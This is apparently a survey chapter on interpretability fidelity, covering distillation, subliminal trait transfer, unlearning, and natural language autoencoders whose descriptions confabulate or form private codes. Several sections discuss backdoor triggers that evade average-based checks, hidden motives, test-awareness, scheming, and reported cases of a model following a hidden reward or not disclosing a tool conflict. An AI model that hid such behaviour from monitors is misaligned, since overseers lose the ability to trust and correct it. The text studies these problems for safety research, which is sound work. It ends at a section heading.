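A surrogate can be a neural network as well as a decision tree or a linear model. In distillation, a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher", usually because the student takes less compute to run. Students are often too complicated to read as explanations, but they show how much of a teacher's computation a network can learn from the teacher's outputs.

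The standard method, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the logits by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities, and trains the student to minimize

KL(p_teacher‖p_student).

If a teacher's logits for three tokens are 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At T = 2 they are about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight in the student's training, whereas they contribute very little to the ordinary KL divergence.

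*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared how GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12, continue a series of numbers. Both models had attention heads that found the numbers, moved that information to the end of the text, and helped produce the next number. The student depended on each head far more. Ablating the head that finds numbers reduced the logit difference by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student. The student also seemed to do in one MLP what the teacher did in two, and it had no equivalent of a teacher MLP that pushed the answer toward the wrong number.

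A tree or a student with fewer parts may therefore make a network look more fragile than it is. Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well a student's important components match the teacher's. The score was lower for BERT and its student (0.89) than for the GPT-2 pair (0.95), although the BERT models performed more similarly on the number task. But both BERT models performed poorly, with logit differences of 0.71 and −0.17, so their similar performance isn't strong evidence that they had learned the same behavior.

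### Matching hidden layers and circuits

The student can also be trained to match some of the teacher's activations as well as its outputs. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) compared several training targets, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as students. The two tasks were remembering which box held which object and working out what a character in a story believes.

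Since the models differ in size, their activations can't match number by number. Wadhwa and colleagues instead used centered kernel alignment (CKA), the comparison of similarity matrices described earlier, and trained the student on

task loss + λ Σ (1 − CKA), summed over matched pairs of components.

They took attention heads from circuits for each task and paired student and teacher heads that reduced performance by similar amounts when ablated. The table gives the share of correct answers.

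| Training target | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities only | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Answers and whole attention layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers and paired circuit heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

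The teacher scored 0.85 on boxes and 0.76 on beliefs. Pairing heads by their ablation effects gave the best result every time, though for the smaller student on boxes it beat output matching by only one point. It also changed only 11–15% of the student's attention heads, while output matching changed the whole student. In three of the four cases, matching whole layers was no better than matching output probabilities. Matching the wrong heads was harmful, so representational fidelity between two networks is useful only if we compare the right parts.

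Wadhwa and colleagues tested the smaller student's mechanism on new box prompts, because better answers don't prove that it works like the teacher. CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but the student had trained on that measure, so two other tests are more convincing. The paired heads' attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The rank correlation between the causal importance of the student's heads and that of their partners rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. The student had taken on part of the teacher's mechanism, but the correlation of 0.55 shows that the two still differed considerably.

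### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

A student model can pick up traits of its teacher that the teacher's outputs don't seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

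They also had a theoretical explanation, which is simplest for a single small step of training. Let the student start from weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + d, where d is a small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J here is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each weight. A small step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with the teacher's change is

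dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. So the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about.

Suppose a model with weights (w₁, w₂) outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The student and teacher both start at (1, 1), and the teacher has since moved to (1.2, 1.1). We train the student only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 2.3, and the student's weights become (1.15, 1.15). Its output on (1, 0), which was not in the training data, rises from 1 to 1.15, closer to the teacher's 1.2. A student that started at (3, −1) would also output 2 on (1, 1) before training, but the same training would change its weights to (3.15, −0.85). Its output on (1, 0) would rise from 3 to 3.15, further from the teacher's.

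The effect also appears in small image classifiers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes students that acquire a teacher's trait from auxiliary outputs when both networks have the same initialization.

In language models, much of what passes from teacher to student seems to be one direction in the student's activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift in a teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal. Fine-tuning a student on numbers generated by that teacher shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift removed over half of the trait, and removing the teacher's shift while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Students also learned random directions that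 the researchers had added to a teacher, although these didn't produce a recognizable trait.

Outputs can therefore carry information about internal states that no human reader would notice, but a student model needs similar internals to use that information. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own direction for a trait to its activations, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, a different model with the corresponding trait.

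Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the low-rank adapter and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Wolves appeared in 50% of one student's answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9%.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer with full fine-tuning, in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They found that a shared initialization isn't strictly necessary, although it helped a great deal when students trained on numbers generated by Pythia. Among students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of the target animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both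 initialization and the order of their training data.

When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, so the frequencies alone carried some of the signal. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage over mixed pairs. The probabilities include one for the target animal's name even when the text never mentions it. In one test between Pythia models of different sizes, removing animal names from the training loss eliminated almost all the transfer. Some transfer remained after the same removal when teacher and student were the same model, so there may be an ordinary signal that many students can use and a weaker one that depends on shared internals.

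*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds a way to find such traits without the teacher's data. The method identifies them from the changes to the student's weights, using word directions computed from the base model.

### Knowledge that outputs leave behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on something the teacher still has. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. The bilingual model's outputs then looked like those of a model that had never learned Korean.

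The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The researchers found the same result for arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the suppressed skills. So even a nearly perfect match in outputs, including on the suppressed subject, didn't reveal which model still had the knowledge in its weights.

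In practice, developers don't have a model to copy that completely lacks the unwanted skill. Lee and colleagues therefore used three existing methods to suppress the skill, then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized student. The students kept the wanted skills and were much slower to relearn the suppressed ones, though the benefit was smaller when the suppression had worked poorly. To reduce computation, the student can instead start from a partly randomized copy of the suppressed model. At the strongest setting, this student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

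This is compatible with subliminal learning. The instruction to love cats slightly changed which numbers the teacher wrote, and a student could learn from that change. Suppression training had removed most signs of Korean from the teacher's outputs, so a new student had little to learn from, even though the knowledge was still in the teacher's weights. The student's starting weights matter in both cases. A student that shares the teacher's weights can pick up the same trait from slight changes in the outputs, and a model that already knows Korean can keep that knowledge while copying a model that doesn't.

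The new student is a better model than its teacher for a developer who wants the skill gone. It would be a misleading explanation of the teacher, though, because it would correctly predict the teacher's poor Korean but not how quickly a little fine-tuning could restore the skill.

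## Is a text description true if the activation can be rebuilt from it?

A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation closely and still make many false claims. This is a problem for the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models in which one translates an activation into English and the other translates the English back into an activation. Unlike a surrogate, an NLA has to reproduce the network's internal state, so it applies the standard of representational fidelity to text.

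### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method in May 2026 and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. They start with two copies of the model they want to explain. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the vector for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the paragraphs, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its final state into a vector. If h is the activation, z the text and R the reconstructor, training minimizes the average of

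‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the text only has to convey its direction.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask it to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Because Claude doesn't see the activations, the NLA starts out imitating guesses about what a model might represent.

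In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer samples descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. If two descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.3 and 0.5, the first gets the higher reward, whether or not its claims are true. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from how it wrote after the warm start. The finished NLAs have an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

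Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective forces the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while explained variance kept rising. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable, but neither rewards it for being true. Even so, Anthropic writes in *Natural language autoencoders*, its public announcement of the method, that it considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

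There is some evidence that better reconstruction leads to more informative descriptions. On five tests where the researchers could tell what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions improved during training. Some gains were small, and on one test the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

### True themes, false details

The descriptions also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that didn't appear in the text. According to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), the source text supported 64% of this NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Most of the false claims were still related to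 the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the reconstructor could help sort true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

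Zhang and Turner tested more directly whether training on reconstruction favors true descriptions. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start, and the other had a warm start on false statements that Claude wrote related to each snippet. After reinforcement learning, the explained variance was 0.70 for the ordinary NLA and 0.68 for the other. Another Claude model judged the claims against the source text and rated 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had also made the ordinary NLA less accurate, since 21% of its claims were plausible after the warm start.

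One likely reason is that a few true words supply most of the information needed to rebuild the activation. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached an explained variance of 0.67. The false claims may also vary predictably with the text, so the reconstructor can learn to use them.

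Training for reconstruction removes some bad content. When Zhang and Turner ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence repeated for every activation can't help distinguish them, and it uses up some of the limited tokens. Training therefore penalizes text that doesn't help rebuild the activation, but a false claim can still help rebuild it.

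These were small NLAs trained on little data. The one for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, but its explained variance was lower, at 0.61. The comparison is rough because the models and training data differ, but in this case a higher reconstruction score did not indicate a more truthful NLA.

### Flipping one claim at a time

An average over whole descriptions can't show which claims the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing a single claim to a false alternative and measuring how much the reconstruction suffered. The score is

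r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor),

where "cosine" is the similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, and "floor" is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. If the floor were 0.5 and the similarity 0.92, the score would be 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. Suppose a description names a Korean king, and replacing the name with another king's lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.05, the name isn't grounded.

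On a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.84. About 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold, and 4.2% at a looser threshold of 0.02. The score stayed high when the text was paraphrased but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends more on the text's general subject than on particular facts.

The 2% is a lower bound because the reconstruction isn't very sensitive to any one statement. One control appended statements to the descriptions and ranked the results by score. The ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test also detects real dependence only 28% of the time, the true share would be nearer 7% or 8%. This is a rough guess because the two tests differ, but even at 8%, most of the specific claims would be ungrounded.

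Many of the specifics seem to be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered the general subject about three times as accurately as specific facts. The verbalizer therefore has to write a detailed description from an activation that may contain few details. Because it is a full language model, it can fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but a separate audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the metric, as Goodhart's law predicts.

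### Private codes

A reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a merchant sold a lamp whenever the merchant in the story sold a carpet. The reconstructor can learn to treat "lamp" as "carpet" and rebuild the activation perfectly, even though the description misleads a human reader. Dingeto calls such wording a private code.

To look for these codes, Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in the blanks of a template, so the true content was always known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard NLA training. For the affected blanks, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. One code used a blank that the model hadn't reached yet when it produced the activation. The claim about that blank couldn't have described anything in the activation and served only as a channel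 between the two models.

The test for a code is to replace the reconstructor with one that never trained on that verbalizer's descriptions. With the new reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded blanks fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while true claims remained grounded. If the new reconstructor had merely been worse, grounding should have fallen for both.

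Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. His study comes from emergent communication, a field that examines the languages artificial agents develop when they have to solve a task together. If V is the verbalizer and σ is any reversible relabeling of its texts, we can apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes and have the reconstructor undo it first:

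(R σ⁻¹)(σ V) = R V

The relabeling cancels, just as Q and Q⁻¹ did in the two-layer linear network, so every reconstruction stays the same. If σ swaps "rewarded" and "penalized", a human reader will believe the opposite of what the verbalizer originally wrote, even though the score stays the same.

The proof shows that harmful relabelings are possible, though the warm start and KL penalty make extreme ones unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording or order. These tests could still miss a consistent swap of meanings, because the reconstructor might treat "punished" the same way as "penalized".

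### Training the model to be readable

Since changing the verbalizer didn't help, Dingeto proposes changing the model that people want to explain. Simple linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to recover content that the developer has chosen in advance. The model trains on

language-modeling loss + w × prediction loss,

where w sets how much the second part matters. This rewards the model for storing the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read.

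On the template texts, separately trained probes could then read all of the chosen content, and the model's loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on this model described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, which wasn't distinguishable from zero. For 512 words the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, though the prediction loss was also given ten times the weight. The share of a new verbalizer's stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, so most were still false. Grounded but false wording became less common, though it didn't disappear.

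A probe was more reliable than the text. It ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the model without the extra training. Dingeto therefore recommends using the verbalizer to suggest claims and the probe to check them.

This remedy covers only content that someone thought to choose, and it gave no advantage on other words. It has to be part of training, and its benefit fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning if the predictors are removed. It also shows only what an activation stores. When Dingeto swapped the chosen content in the activations, the model's behavior hardly changed, so the model may store the content without using it.

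### Identifying a state and describing its role

A description could be accurate about everything an activation contains and still be wrong about what the activation does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which claims that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction score only as far as the change in wording moved the reconstructed vector.

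They give another example using a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how Texas helps the model get from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give both descriptions the same score.

Deleting true claims lowered the reconstruction score more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that all of those claims were about the input text, so the test didn't cover claims about what a state does. They also argue that the score depends on closeness in activation space, which would explain why related false claims mattered more than unrelated ones. On this view, true claims mattered most because they tend to be closest.

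The steering experiments are a better reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two resulting vectors, they changed the activation at the line break to

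h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

so that the added vector was α times as long as the activation. With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the state at the line break can affect the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was true. The reconstructor might produce nearly the same mouse-minus-rabbit direction from any pair of texts with those words, whether or not the model had been planning to write "rabbit". A more precise test is to replace the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

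A second experiment avoids naming the desired answer. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation, although the setup was fragile and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

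Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the answer. But they argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, either of which would respond to the steering in the same way. They also note that the evidence comes from changing the model and watching its behavior, so it doesn't support the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it suggests using the score as a quick first check. They propose editing what a description says about a state's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the claim stays marked as unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

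Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already take a similar approach. They read descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and treat the result as a hypothesis to check by other means. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" active before the tool returned anything.

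Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are least available where people most want to use NLAs. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Researchers can make a prompt more realistic and see whether the NLA's descriptions mention testing less often, but a state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way.

### Telling a true account from a near miss

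A description is useful to someone monitoring a model if it helps them reject a false account of what happened. Denamganaï notes that NLA training never tests this. The reconstructor has to rebuild one activation and is never given competing accounts to choose between.

He therefore built lineups from 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. Each contained one true account of some aspect of the conversation and up to eight fluent rivals with one or two claims changed. A language model acting as judge read the NLA's description and picked an account. Its score was the share of rivals that the true account beat. Since a lineup can give away its answer, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and calculated

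gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score).

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. The Qwen descriptions were much more useful for picking out the right conversation when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. On that test, nearly every method that read the descriptions or the activations gained 58% to 74%. This fits the earlier finding that the descriptions tend to get themes right and details wrong.

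Private codes between a verbalizer and its reconstructor don't explain the poor results. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor separated true accounts from rivals as well as the reconstructor trained with Qwen's verbalizer. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage of about 12 percentage points, but the advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, and he can't explain why. Both NLAs did badly at telling true accounts from rivals anyway.

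To address the objection that nobody needs an NLA to learn what a conversation was about, Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions revealed something the conversation doesn't settle, which was whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. He checked this by asking the same question without the hint. A linear probe could partly tell from the activation whether the hint had made the difference, ranking pairs correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma. But none of the 465 Qwen descriptions and 630 Gemma descriptions he examined at the same position mentioned a hint. Once he removed a shortcut that relied on knowing the right answers, no method that read the descriptions gained more than 8%. He tested only one task and one token position per prompt, so a description from another position might have included the hint. Still, the NLA clearly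 left out something that affected the output and that a much simpler method could detect.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs access to several layers and token positions and reduced the number of false claims. Results on all their evaluations improved early in training, but continued training made results on some of the auditing evaluations worse. A developer who uses only reconstruction error to decide when to stop training may therefore stop too late.

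## Which hidden computations can each standard miss?

The descriptions that never mentioned a hint came from imperfect NLAs, so a better reconstruction might have fixed them. But some omissions would remain even with a perfect reconstruction, because a fidelity score covers only the tested inputs and the quantity it measures. An explanation could match a network exactly on every ordinary input, either in its outputs or in its activations at every layer, including the final token scores. How much it could still leave out depends on the kind of misbehavior.

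### Four cases

If a model insults users in everyday conversations, both explanations must reproduce the insults, but the one that matches only outputs could still give the wrong cause.

Both standards can miss misbehavior that needs a rare trigger. Suppose a network turns inputs x₁ and x₂ into the hidden state (x₁, 5x₂) and outputs the sum of the two hidden values. On ordinary inputs, x₂ is always 0, so the hidden state is (x₁, 0) and the output is x₁. An explanation that ignores x₂ matches both exactly on these inputs, but on the trigger input (1, 1), the network outputs 6 and the explanation outputs 1. A real trigger detector might leave traces in the activations on ordinary inputs, for example by measuring how closely each text resembles the trigger. A perfect reconstruction of the activations would have to include those traces.

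A model can also give acceptable outputs for a bad reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault. The model might predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. An explanation that matches only outputs doesn't have to distinguish these cases. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues warn that finding no "deception circuit" in a replacement model doesn't mean the original has none.

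An explanation that matches activations must preserve whatever distinguishes the two cases inside the model, but it may omit a motive that never changes. ARC also describes a model that predicts videos accurately only because it expects this to help it survive. On the training data, the model always decides to be honest. If that decision always adds the same amount to the activations, an SAE can include that amount in its constant vector. For example, the constant (0, 5) and one feature along (1, 0) perfectly reconstruct the activations (3, 5), (1, 5) and (4, 5), and no feature represents the 5.

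Finally, a model might represent that it is probably being tested but give the same answer it would have given otherwise. Only an explanation that matches activations has to include that representation. Neither standard requires an explanation to include knowledge stored in the weights, such as the bilingual model's suppressed Korean, if ordinary inputs never bring it into the activations.

| Hidden computation | Must perfect behavioral fidelity include it? | Must perfect representational fidelity include it? |
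|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior visible on ordinary inputs | Yes, though perhaps with the wrong cause | Yes |
| Misbehavior only on a trigger absent from ordinary inputs | No | No, except for any traces on ordinary inputs |
| Bad motive behind acceptable outputs | No | Yes, but perhaps only as a constant |
| Knowledge or suspicion in the activations that doesn't yet affect outputs | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the explanation has to contain the information. Someone still has to find it among thousands of features and recognize what it means.

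### How averages hide rare events

Real explanations have some error, and researchers usually report the average. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million, and the explanation's KL divergence on that input is 10 nats. The divergence would be about that large if the network were almost certain of a token to which the explanation gave a probability of 0.00005. This huge error adds only 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats to the average. Braun and colleagues compared three GPT-2 SAEs closely, and the lowest loss increase among them was 0.125 nats, about 12,500 times as much.

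Explained variance is just as insensitive to the trigger. If the trigger adds a vector whose squared length equals the total variance of the activations, it accounts for only about a millionth of that variance. Omitting it would lower a score of 0.8 to about 0.799999. The vector would have to be 100 times as long to account for 1% of the variance.

The data used to train the explanation may also not contain the trigger. Braun and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 400,000 passages. If one passage in a million contained a trigger, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of theirs did.

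### Information the network doesn't use

The two training objectives also lead to different mistakes. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behavior on the training distribution. By this definition, a suspicion that hasn't yet changed any output is unimportant. An SAE trained on outputs may discard it, just as Braun and colleagues' SAE mostly discarded GPT-2's highest-variance direction. An SAE trained on activations is more likely to keep the suspicion if it varies enough, but it will also keep information the network never uses. This can raise false alarms, because a feature for deception may reflect a topic the model has recognized rather than a plan it is following.

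Networks can store information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to identify the tense of new sentences from the networks' internal vectors. For a simple network that adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was almost the same, 82.4%, when the network had trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses.

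Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61% but still barely depended on whether the training data had mixed tenses. These networks were much smaller and simpler than today's language models, which have far more room for unused information.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading what the network represents. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. If a probe scored 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task, the 97% would be weak evidence of what the network represents.

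Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by removing it from the activations, an approach that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses as a response to the limits of probing. If the outputs stay the same, the network probably wasn't using the information on those inputs. But removing a dormant suspicion would also leave the outputs unchanged, so the test can't distinguish harmless leftover information from information the model might act on later. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a similar problem for explanations in general. They need to cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, even when the scheming doesn't affect performance, but they can't feasibly cover everything else that doesn't affect it.

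### Worst cases and chosen inputs

Reporting the largest error instead of the average would stop ordinary inputs from diluting the rare 10-nat error, but only if the test set includes the trigger. Nobody can test every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Researchers can search for inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree, but theory shows that no efficient method that only queries a model can find certain kinds of planted behavior.

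Choosing test inputs helps when researchers can guess what to look for. If 10 of 1,000 test prompts contain the trigger, missing it adds 0.1 nats to the average error instead of 0.00001. To find a dormant suspicion, researchers could choose prompts where acting on it would benefit the model. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers also state what fraction of the behaviors, features or computations they examined. If an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation, a deception circuit could be in the other 70%.

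ARC hopes to estimate rare misbehavior without waiting for an example of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a multilayer perceptron's average output from its weights. On average over random weights, this is more efficient than running the network on sampled inputs. Trained networks have much more structure, and their weights could in principle hide it. Most cryptographers believe that someone could rewrite any program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behavior. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

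### Reconstruction error as an alarm

A trigger that is undetectable in an average may be easy to detect on the one input that contains it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes detection methods that assume a model trained on normal data will reconstruct normal inputs better than anomalies. Such a method would work in the two-input network above. A dictionary trained on ordinary inputs needs only the direction (1, 0), so it would reconstruct the triggered state (1, 5) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 25, compared with 0 on ordinary inputs.

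SAEs for language models have substantial errors on ordinary inputs too. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that inserting an SAE can degrade a model to the level of one trained with 10% as much compute. If much of the error comes from features the SAE hasn't learned, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also suggests, a large error may just mean that the text is about an unusual subject. Since the error's size is largely predictable from the activation, an alarm might work better if it responded only to errors larger than predicted. But a trigger that activates two familiar features that had never appeared together may cause no extra error, because the SAE can still reconstruct their sum.

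An alarm can look at which features are active instead. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers. For each new image, they compared its feature strengths with the average for the class the network had predicted. They report AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image looks more suspicious than a random familiar one (0.5 is guessing). On images of unfamiliar kinds, their method averaged 0.924 with a vision transformer, while the best of seven existing methods averaged 0.894. With an older type of network, the lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893.

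Adding earlier layers improved detection on every dataset. Images with noise and other corruptions were distinguishable from normal ones in the middle layers but largely indistinguishable by the last layer, which supports checking activations. Still, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method also accepted 26% of unfamiliar ones.

False alarms would be a serious problem when misbehavior is rare. If one input in a million triggers the misbehavior, an alarm that goes off on 1% of normal inputs would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each real trigger, even if it caught every trigger.

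### Detecting an unusual mechanism

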